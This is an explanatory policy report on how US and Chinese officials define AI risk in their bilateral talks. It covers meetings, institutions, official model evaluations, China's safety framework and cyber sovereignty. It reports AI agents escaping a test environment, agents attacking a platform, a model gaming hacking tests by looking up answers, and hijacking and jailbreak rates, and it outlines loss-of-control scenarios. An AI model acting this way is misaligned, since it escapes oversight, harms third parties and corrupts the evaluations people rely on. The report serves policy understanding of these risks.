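# How the United States and China define AI risk differently in their bilateral talks

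## The talks and the people who conduct them

The United States and China have talked about the risks of artificial intelligence since November 2023. They held one formal round in Geneva in 2024 and, after a gap of more than two years, several meetings close together in the autumn of 2026. Both governments hold that AI can do serious harm, but they have different harms in mind. US officials have mostly raised deliberate misuse, military AI and the safety of the most advanced models. Chinese officials have mostly raised national sovereignty, every country's right to develop the technology, the damage they attribute to US technology restrictions, and the case for making rules through the United Nations. Joe Biden was US president when the talks began, and Donald Trump has been since January 2025. Xi Jinping has led China throughout.

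Much of the conversation concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier one year is usually behind it the next. One model that mattered to the talks was Mythos, which the US company Anthropic released in April 2026. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks was unprecedented, and that senior people in both countries grew more worried about AI after its release.

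Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general rather than AI that surpasses humans. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in US documents is therefore the same as the "AI dialogue" in Chinese ones.

### What a dialogue is, and how outsiders learn about it

In a government-to-government AI dialogue, officials who can speak for their states meet one or more times to exchange views on AI in private. Unlike a treaty negotiation, a dialogue need not produce a joint text, and the exchange binds nobody. Academics, company staff and retired officials from the two countries discuss the same subjects at many unofficial meetings, but they cannot commit anyone.

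The stated aims are modest. Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) says the current dialogue is for exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, went a little further in a speech on 10 November 2026. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. Neither aim requires a government to restrain its own companies. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead.

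Some former US officials think such talks are worth having even if they produce no agreement. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in July 2026 that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going", as Chow reported. Chu also spoke of understanding Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Her argument for holding talks is reasonable, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them a reason to say little during the talks.

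The meetings are private, so outsiders rely heavily on readouts, the summaries that each government publishes separately. After US and Chinese officials met in New York on 20 September 2026, Xinhua published a brief readout that described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth, and constructive". On AI, it said only that the two sides had held a dialogue on related issues. Bessent told reporters the same day about a US proposal for a notification system. The Chinese delegation did not speak to reporters, according to *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026), an AFP report carried by eNCA. The public record of that session's AI discussion therefore comes almost entirely from the US side. Readouts are selective, so a subject missing from one may still have come up.

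In a television interview after the New York talks, Bessent listed the subjects that the United States wants to discuss. They are AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that escape control, and non-state actors, particularly those in cyberspace. Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reported the list.

A framing is the way a government describes a subject, including what it counts as the problem and who is at fault. In the same interview, Bessent discussed a recent case in which agents belonging to the US company OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI tools. He held OpenAI's management responsible and added that the laboratories must answer for their own actions, which frames the attack as a company's fault. Another government could put the same attack on its agenda and frame it as a gap in international rules. The two delegations would then be discussing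 one event while disagreeing about what went wrong and who should fix it.

### The meetings

The table lists the main occasions on which the two governments arranged talks on AI, held them, or reached an understanding about the technology.

| Date | Place | US lead | Chinese lead | Outcome on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Woodside, California | President Biden | President Xi | Agreement to open government talks on AI |
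| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Tarun Chhabra (White House) and Seth Center (State Department) | Yang Tao (foreign ministry) | First round of talks; no joint statement |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima | President Biden | President Xi | Shared position on human control over nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Beijing | President Trump | President Xi | Agreement to a new round of talks on AI |
| 20 September 2026 | New York | Treasury Secretary Bessent | Vice Premier He Lifeng | First AI dialogue within the trade consultations |
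| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington | President Trump | President Xi | Agreement on a regular AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | President Trump | President Xi | Understanding on human involvement in military uses of AI, by Bessent's account |

Most of these were meetings between presidents, where AI was one of many subjects. Delegations of officials met with AI as a named agenda item only in Geneva and New York, and only the Geneva meeting was entirely about AI. The Biden administration left office without holding a second round.

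The Beijing summit restarted the process, though Chow noted that the two governments had still announced few details by July. They next discussed AI in New York, during the eighth round of trade consultations between US and Chinese economic officials. The officials met for around eight hours at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase, and also discussed issues including tariffs and rare earths. Neither government has said how much of that time went to AI. A spokesman for the Chinese commerce ministry described the session as the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva, outside that mechanism.

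In New York the US side proposed a notification mechanism for any incident "that rises up to a national security level from AI", in Bessent's words. Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit within days, and by the end of it both governments had announced the result, a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described a summit without major breakthroughs, but also reported analysts' view that the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. In a speech on 10 November, seven weeks later, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, not as something already operating.

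The two governments had also promised another AI exchange by the end of November. Xinhua's September report put the next round of the dialogue in November, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. Bessent said after New York that senior officials from both countries would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and how to communicate about them.

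It is not clear whether this round took place as the working session Bessent described in September. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), and discussed AI. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which served as the Chinese readout, mentions no separate session between the AI delegations. Nor does AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report based on Bessent's own account of the trip. These omissions are weak evidence that no session took place. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the November round. Bessent had told his New York audience that the presidents' meeting itself would advance the dialogue.

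The two presidents are due to meet again at the summit of the G20, the group of major economies, in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year, after Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Bessent said in the November speech that the two countries' leaders had never met in person so many times within one year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Reuters expected the presidents to deal with tariff cuts and the fate of their tariff truce in Miami, which will leave less time for AI.

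### Who speaks for each government

The White House makes the final decisions on the American side. The president attends the summits, and the staff of the National Security Council, who coordinate foreign and security policy across the departments, prepare positions and sometimes negotiate. Chhabra, who co-led the delegation to Geneva, was on the council's staff. After a summit, the White House usually publishes the main US account of what the leaders agreed. In September 2026 that account was a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

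The State Department, which runs US diplomacy, shared the lead at Geneva through Center, its acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. In 2026 the Treasury took over the leading role, a seemingly odd choice for talks about AI safety. A senior administration official told the news site Axios that it made sense for Treasury Secretary Bessent to lead because he and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, are the main officials for China policy. ifeng's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险* (2026) relayed the Axios report in Chinese. Bessent had also already been involved in AI issues. He was one of the few cabinet members who joined Trump in talks with the heads of leading AI companies at the G7 summit in June, and he had helped to calm a dispute between Anthropic and the White House.

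The US Commerce Department does not lead the dialogue, but it affects the atmosphere because it, rather than Bessent's department, controls exports of advanced chips to China. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it moved to tighten those controls further. Bessent, who negotiates with He Lifeng, had earlier disagreed publicly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, but played down their differences after the Shenzhen meeting.

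China's foreign ministry led the country's delegation at Geneva, when Yang headed the ministry's department covering North America. The minister, Wang Yi, also sits on the Political Bureau of the Communist Party's Central Committee, so he ranks well above an ordinary minister. He remains one of the main public voices on AI between the two countries. In October 2026 he told two American visitors that China and the United States had the capability and responsibility to develop and govern AI well together, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The ministry's spokesmen also take questions on the dialogue, and AI governance was the focus of their first regular press conference after the Washington visit, according to Sina's *中美元首会晤后首场蓝厅记者会 记者们都在问什么* (2026).

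China's negotiating has moved to economic and trade officials, much as it has in the United States. He Lifeng, a vice premier and so one of the deputies to the head of China's government, is responsible for economic and trade affairs with the United States. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话；第八轮经贸磋商达成了多项共识* reported that the commerce ministry named him and Bessent as the two leads for the AI dialogue in New York. Li Chenggang, a senior trade negotiator whom Beijing had promoted shortly before the talks, also attended. He Yadong, the spokesman who announced the dialogue, is a different person from the vice premier.

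Security staff and diplomats conducted the AI talks in 2024, and economic officials did in 2026. One clear advantage of the newer arrangement is that Bessent and He Lifeng already meet often and have a working relationship. It also makes AI part of the same negotiations as tariffs, rare earths and soybeans. The commerce ministry has said that follow-up work will stay within the trade consultations, so for now the officials who negotiate import duties will also discuss risks such as runaway AI agents.

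## What each government counts as an AI risk

Most of the harms the two governments attribute to AI fall into four categories. Misuse is deliberate harmful use of AI by a person, group or state, such as a criminal using a model to write malicious software. An accident is unintended harm, as when a doctor trusts a mistaken diagnosis from a hospital's AI system. Loss of control is when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. Harm to political or social order is damage to a state's authority, public beliefs, or institutions such as work, schooling and the family.

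These kinds of risk overlap because misuse, accident and loss of control are causes of harm, and political and social order is one of the things they can harm. A foreign agency that floods a country with AI-made fake news is both misusing AI and damaging political order. A chatbot that invents a scandal about a minister can do similar damage by accident. Two governments can therefore agree on what caused an incident and still disagree about whether it did any harm.

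### The American list under Biden and Trump

Biden set out a broad view of AI risk in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. The order covered discrimination, privacy and the treatment of workers as well as weapons, and it imposed safety-testing requirements on prominent developers, as *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) recounts. Biden also singled out the most dangerous models, which he defined by their potential to help non-experts obtain weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

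Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his own Executive Order 14179 shifted federal policy toward competitiveness and innovation. Congress had passed no binding AI law by early 2026. The evidence for what the Trump administration counts as a risk therefore comes from voluntary guidance, official tests and speeches.

In the United States, accidents still count as an AI risk mainly in government guidance. In its AI Risk Management Framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to define risks based on the setting where they use a system, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a study of which words occur together in US, EU and Chinese policy texts, finds that American policymakers think similarly. In its interpretation, they respond to demonstrable harms from failing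 systems and do not class a technology as dangerous in itself.

The change of priorities is clearest at the US AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration set up inside NIST. In June 2025 Trump's administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI says its job is to assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI, the adoption of foreign systems, international competition, and the security flaws and "malign foreign influence" that may come with an adversary's models. Discrimination and workers' rights are not on that list. When CAISI tests models for dangerous uses, it looks mostly at hacking and biology.

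Bessent named a risk that fits none of the four kinds. "The biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us," he told the Economic Club of New York on 23 June 2026, ranking it above safety and job losses, as Seth reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). This risk would come true if Chinese companies built better models than American companies, even if no model malfunctioned and nobody misused one. Bessent may have meant it as shorthand for what a Chinese government with the best AI could do, but the risk he named was China getting ahead.

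If falling behind is the biggest risk, any precaution that slows American companies adds to it, and a safety measure is justified only if its benefits outweigh the delay. *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that in September the administration was still rejecting calls from the industry to slow development, citing the race with China. In a statement to Curi and Caputo the same week, Bessent began by saying that the United States remained the leader in AI, then said it was open to discussions on "avoiding shared risks".

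In June he had also said that the Chinese are willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead". An official who believes this has a reason to be careful about sharing safety methods that would also help Chinese developers catch up.

### What American officials measured in Chinese models

CAISI has quantified these concerns by evaluating Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, with the widest margins in software engineering and hacking.

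Two of the tests concerned security. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those running on frontier American models. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and passed on login details. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model answers when it should refuse. With one common technique, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

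Users anywhere, including in China, would want to know about weaknesses like these. But Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented them as the result of a contest, calling the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and saying it made clear that "American AI dominates". CAISI also reported DeepSeek's popularity as a separate finding, noting that downloads had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

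The evaluation also covered politics. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The questions came from a "politically sensitive" set, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Two months later, CAISI plotted a "CCP alignment score" for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its evaluations of three newer Chinese models in 2026 contain no such measure. CAISI may have stopped measuring this or may have left it out of these reports, but the published tests have become narrower.

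One of the 2026 evaluations measured little except the gap between the countries. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It inferred each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which benchmark tasks each model solved, treating the chance of success as an S-shaped function of ability minus difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 for ability and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of success, so GPT-5.5 had more than twelve times DeepSeek's odds of solving any given task.

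The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that are not public, which makes its longer estimate more credible. Hacking was one of the five subjects, but in this report CAISI scored it as an ability, like mathematics, and did not test safeguards. The report comes closer than anything else in the official record to measuring the risk that Bessent described seven weeks later.

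CAISI examined misuse again in July in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means its developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter it. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, a clear improvement on the DeepSeek models of 2025. It refused most requests that stated a malicious hacking purpose, but it refused none of the ten tasks that required it to build working attacks on software and stated no bad intent. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models.

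A joint test with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) followed two weeks later. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). In 41 attempts, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which was running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The leading models reached it in an average of 20 of 41 attempts.

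The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one attempt out of ten. Its safeguards never stopped it from attempting the attack. The simulated network had no defenders, so this is evidence that the model can attack small, poorly protected organisations, but not much more.

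The evaluators switched off the American models' outer safeguards for these capability tests, so the figures show that American companies had built models that were more capable of carrying out attacks. The American concern about Chinese models is specifically that their weights are public, which allows anyone running them to remove their safeguards.

### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

The fullest official Chinese list of AI risks comes from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes many of the country's technical standards for AI under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. TC260 has issued a framework every September since 2024. The first, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), divides risks into "inherent" ones, which come from the technology, and "application" ones, which come from its use.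 The last column of the table sorts the committee's entries into the four kinds defined above.

| Class | Category | What TC260 lists in version 1.0 | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | Unexplainable decisions, bias, fragility, theft and tampering, false output, attacks that trick the model | Accident, misuse |
| Inherent | Data | Illegal collection, improper or poisoned training data, careless labelling, leaks | Accident, misuse |
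| Inherent | AI systems | Flaws and backdoors, attacks on computing infrastructure, supplies cut off by other countries' export restrictions | Accident, misuse; export restrictions fit none |
| Application | Cyberspace | Harmful content, AI output passed off as real, leaks by staff, cyberattacks, flaws inherited from reused models | All except loss of control |
| Application | Real world | Failures in finance, energy or transport; crime; nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | Accident, misuse |
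| Application | Cognitive | "Information cocoons" that narrow what people see; "cognitive warfare" | Harm to political or social order |
| Application | Ethical | Discrimination, a wider gap between regions, upheaval in traditional social order, AI that escapes human control | Harm to political or social order, loss of control |

Several of these categories include threats to political order. Under harmful content, TC260 lists threats to "ideological security" in the same sentence as threats to citizens' lives and property. Under cognitive warfare, it lists interference in other countries' internal affairs and harm to their sovereignty. The social order category extends to changes in traditional views on employment, fertility and education.

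In its entry on weapons, TC260 is concerned that AI will greatly reduce what non-experts need to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" such weapons, a phrase very close to one in Biden's order of the year before. The list ends with a short entry on loss of control, which describes AI that might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The committee and its list put this risk under ethics, after changes in people's views on employment, fertility and education, which did not suggest urgency.

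TC260 gave loss of control more prominence in version 2.0 of its framework, released on 15 September 2025. It added a governing principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and an appendix that calls for humans to keep the final decision. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that the proposed safeguards include "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. According to the framework, as quoted in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a sudden leap in AI's intelligence "cannot be excluded" and could leave AI competing with humanity for control.

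Version 2.0 also has a longer passage on weapons, under a heading that refers to "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The risk is that extremists or terrorists will use AI to acquire that knowledge. This is misuse, and the AI system could be working exactly as its operators intended. Counting mentions of "loss of control" in Chinese documents will therefore overstate how much they discuss runaway AI.

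The other main addition was a third class, "derivative" risks, for AI's effects on society. It covers falling demand for labour, pressure on electricity, land and water, emotional dependence on human-like chatbots, and damage to independent learning. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European office that monitors Chinese standards, the committee also introduced five levels of severity, from low to extremely serious. A system's level depends on how intelligent it is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

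Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, six days before the New York talks. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, and that digital risks are spreading into the physical world. It adds that models have begun to improve themselves, so people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human control. A new appendix covers only AI agents.

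China's AI Safety Governance Framework is not law, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes version 2.0 as non-binding guidance. In an interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, called version 3.0 a yardstick that regulators can measure companies against. But version 3.0 does have official backing. The Cyberspace Administration guided the drafting, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), and China Daily, a state newspaper, attributed the document to the Chinese government in *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

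China's binding rules suggest different priorities. The 2023 measures on generative AI require services that can influence public opinion to undergo security assessments and adhere to "core socialist values." Sheehan and Singer think the main purpose of China's binding AI regulation has been to control politically sensitive content, and they do not expect that to change. They still take the framework's newer entries on weapons and runaway AI seriously, partly because the framework seems to be aimed more at Chinese ministries and developers than at foreigners. TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at a UN meeting a week later, where China had a worldwide audience.

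### One word for safety and security

The Chinese title of the framework contains the word *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety (against accidents) and security (against threats). English speakers usually have to choose one, and TC260's translators have used both. On the cover of version 3.0, *anquan* is "Safety" in the document's title and "security" in the committee's name. The opening principle in Chinese uses the word three times. In the English text of version 1.0, nearly the same passage has "security" twice, as the counterpart of development, and "AI safety risks" once. Jiang, writing in English for a Chinese state newspaper, likewise uses "AI safety" and "AI security risks" for the same subject.

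In English, the choice between "safety" and "security" affects the meaning. The two words were only weakly associated in the American policy texts that *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* examined, scoring 0.154 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means that they always appear together. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to show that it would concentrate on crime and national security, but both names can be translated the same way in Chinese.

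The Chinese word *anquan*, translated as "safety" in "AI safety", also covers national security, cybersecurity and ideological security. An English reader who sees "AI safety" on a Chinese document will probably expect it to discuss faulty or runaway systems, and may take the lines about ideology for a political addition, though a Chinese reader would need no explanation for them. Translating an American proposal on "AI safety" into Chinese can cause similar confusion, because the proposal may be meant to cover model testing, while *anquan* also covers hostile propaganda and interrupted chip supplies.

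The ambiguity of the Chinese word *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", only partly explains the confusion. TC260 carefully separates technical failure from hostile use in its categories, and its English text uses the heading "Safety and security risks" at one point. Sheehan and Singer observe that the word's meaning depends on context, which a long document provides but a one-sentence readout does not.

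### Four cases

Both governments have treated a chatbot's political answers as a security matter, but an answer that satisfies one can alarm the other. If a chatbot in China gives a frank answer about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, the Chinese government considers that an AI risk. The evidence for this is strong, because the framework lists ideological security and the 2023 measures make content control binding. Beijing also defends such control as a sovereign right. The US government has no comparable objection to a chatbot that criticises a government, but it has treated the opposite answer as a problem. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek counted answers that repeated the Communist Party's account, and CAISI wrote that censorship of model responses may pose a risk to US national security. The American evidence is thinner, since it rests on two evaluations from 2025 and no rule.

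A cyberattack using an open-weight model is the easiest case to classify, because both governments would call it misuse. CAISI tests for this risk directly, and TC260 has listed AI-assisted cyberattacks since version 1.0 of its framework. Version 2.0 adds that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Unofficial exchanges also address this risk. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a participant in one of them discusses shared concerns about cyber and biological risks.

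The two sides would still draw different lessons from the attack. American evaluators would ask which country the model came from and whether its safeguards had held. In version 2.0, TC260 proposed only to strengthen the assessment of flaws that spread from open models, a remedy Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. Wen's interviewer mentioned firmer prohibitions in version 3.0 on how people download and use open models. The Chinese developer Moonshot went further on its own, deliberately limiting the cyberattack abilities of its upgraded Kimi model in October, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026).

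Agents that leave their test environment are harder to classify. In August 2026 the US company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government environment for cyber tests. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported the claim and noted similar breaches involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. If the testers could still shut the model down, the case is not loss of control as defined here and is closer to an accident. Apollo Research, which studies such behaviour, distinguishes by degree between "deviation", "bounded" loss of control and "strict" loss of control. Milder episodes affect only measurement. CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved three hacking exercises by looking up answers online, which made its score unreliable but did not involve breaching any barrier.

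Both governments would probably count a real escape as an AI risk. On the American side, Bessent named agents that escape control among the subjects for the talks, although he treated the Hugging Face attack as a failure of OpenAI's management. UK AISI and CAISI do not mention an escape in their assessment of Kimi K3, which they last updated five days after the newspaper's report, but the incident may have come from separate testing. On the Chinese side, the new appendix covers agents, as does a policy that three agencies issued in May. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) describes that policy as the first to treat agents as a subject of governance in their own right. Both texts are general, and they show that Beijing recognises this type of event but not whether it would publicly acknowledge one involving a Chinese company's model.

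China counts other countries' export restrictions as an AI risk, although a refused chip sale involves no AI system doing anything. In version 1.0 of its framework, TC260 lists "unilateral coercive measures" such as export restrictions among the inherent safety risks of AI, because they can cut off chips, software and tools. The committee objects to restrictions that other countries place on China, but in the same version it tells Chinese providers to comply with export control requirements when they supply models abroad. Version 2.0 still included supply-chain security among its governance measures, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

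The US government regards its chip controls as a protection, so it would not call the refusal an AI risk. On Bessent's ranking, selling the chips would be the danger if they helped China get ahead. In this case, each government sees a risk in what the other regards as a precaution or as ordinary development.

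## Sovereignty, from the internet to AI

Chinese officials defend control over a chatbot's political answers by relying on cyber sovereignty, a doctrine Beijing first developed for the internet. It holds that each state has the right to govern the internet, data and online content within its borders without outside interference. The most exact official definition appears in the Chinese government's *China's Views on the Application of the Principle of Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, which CCDCOE's *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)* dates to December 2021. Under this definition, states have "internal supremacy and external independence" over the infrastructure, organisations, activities, data and information in their territories, meaning that companies and users inside a country cannot overrule the state and foreign governments cannot direct it.

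The Chinese government applies sovereignty to four layers of cyberspace: physical equipment, technical standards, software and content, and users and platforms. The paper does not mention AI, but a chatbot clearly falls under software and content. In that layer, states may regulate how companies develop and run programs, and may restrict information that harms public interests.

### How it differs from similar ideas

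Every state has jurisdiction, the power to make and enforce laws, over the companies and servers in its territory. The Chinese government's definition of cyber sovereignty also includes the right to choose a model of internet governance, an equal say in international rules, and the right to defend national networks. Beijing holds that other states have a duty to respect these rights, and that violating them is a wrongful act under international law.

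Cyber sovereignty limits what foreigners may do from abroad. In February 2026 the United States was planning an online portal to help people in Europe and elsewhere get around censorship, according to CP24's *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026), a Reuters report. If the portal served people in China, Beijing could call it interference even if every server were in the United States.

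Data localisation rules require companies to store certain data inside the country. Article 39 of China's Cybersecurity Law is one such rule, as translated in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. It requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as energy and telecommunications companies, to store personal and "important" data collected in China inside the country, and to undergo a security assessment before sending any abroad. Apple built a data centre in Guizhou province for Chinese users' iCloud data to comply with the law, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025). But a government could adopt such a rule purely to protect privacy, and a government that believes in cyber sovereignty could still let data leave freely.

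European "digital sovereignty" is mostly about dependence on foreign suppliers. In the *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* of November 2025, EU member states describe it as being able to act "without undue reliance on external actors". They want more European chips, cloud services and AI, though not self-sufficiency. They also want individuals and businesses to have this independence, whereas in the Chinese definition sovereignty belongs to states.

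A writer for Verfassungsblog (2025), a site on constitutional law, objected that the Europeans had overlooked the core of legal sovereignty, the ultimate authority to impose and enforce law. The Chinese definition starts from that authority. Fratini, Hine and colleagues (2024) observe in *Digital Sovereignty* that China also emphasised control over content early on. The contrast can be overstated, because the Europeans also want to regulate data and resist disinformation. *An attractive alternative?* (2022) even suggests that the EU may become more receptive to Chinese norms.

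### How the doctrine developed

In June 2010 China's State Council Information Office published a white paper on the internet. Its central claim was that within Chinese territory "the Internet is under the jurisdiction of Chinese sovereignty" (China Daily, *Full Text*, 2010, in English). Foreigners in China could use the internet but had to obey Chinese law. Nobody could publish content that subverted state power, damaged "state honor and interests" or spread rumours. A later section said that national networks might connect but belonged to "different sovereignties". The office also claimed that its regulation followed international practice, as the US Congress's commission on China noted (CECC, *Government White Paper on Internet Claims Free Speech Protected*, 2010).

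The white paper's claim was mainly about China, but five years later, at a conference in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, Xi described sovereignty over the internet as a right of every state. Xi (2015), in *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*, derived "cyber sovereignty" from the sovereign equality of states in the UN Charter. He said each country should choose its own internet policies and take part in international governance as an equal, and none should pursue "cyber hegemony" or interfere in another's internal affairs. DW's *China defends national sovereignty in cyberspace* (2015) reported that day that rights groups thought China was only trying to justify its own controls.

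The Cybersecurity Law, which China's legislature passed in 2016, turned the doctrine into enforceable duties. Article 1 lists "cyberspace sovereignty" among the things the law protects. Under what is now Article 52, regulators who find prohibited information coming from abroad must arrange to block it.

In 2020 China took the doctrine to the UN and applied it to data. In the Global Initiative on Data Security, set out in Zhang's *Letter dated 18 September 2020 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2020), China asked states not to obtain data located in another country through companies or individuals without that country's permission. It said police who need such data should request it through judicial assistance or similar agreements. It also asked states not to make their companies bring home data gathered overseas. Beijing therefore holds that data should stay under the authority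 of the country where it is located, but does not support every localisation rule.

Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. They added provisions on the Communist Party's leadership of cybersecurity work and state support for AI research, along with a general commitment to monitor AI's risks. They also widened the law's reach abroad. Previously, foreigners were liable for attacks on China's critical infrastructure that had grave consequences. Article 77 now covers any foreign activity that endangers China's cybersecurity, and officials can freeze assets if the consequences are grave, as the Library of Congress' *China* (2026) explains.

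This fits poorly with a doctrine about territory. In 2021 the Chinese government had accepted that a state could claim jurisdiction over foreign activities, but only those with a "genuine and substantial connection" to that state. An attack on a Chinese network would surely have such a connection. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Article 77 could give Beijing grounds to act against the company without going through the US government.

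### What passed into AI policy

Seven Chinese agencies issued binding rules for generative AI in July 2023, effective that August. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) contains an English translation. Under Article 2, the measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies and research institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to the public there are exempt.

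Much of Article 4 repeats the content rules of the Cybersecurity Law, including the bans on inciting subversion, separatism and ethnic hatred. Under that law, a platform must delete banned material when it finds its users posting it. The main change is that Article 9 of the AI measures makes the provider responsible as the producer of what its model generates. Article 14 extends the regulators' authority from published text to the model itself, by requiring the provider to correct the model through further training or similar means.

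Under Article 20, if a service from abroad does not comply, the internet regulator tells other agencies to take "technical measures and other necessary measures", the same phrase as in Article 52 of the Cybersecurity Law. The article targets the service, much as internet filtering targets the website. The regulators added it between the draft and the final version, according to the Library of Congress (2023). Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023) points out that they did not expressly forbid people in China to use foreign chatbots.

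Xi extended the international half of the doctrine to AI in October 2023, when he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Beijing sent it to the UN within days, in the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (United Nations, 2023). Xi met Biden at Woodside less than four weeks later. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) is a set of non-binding proposals.

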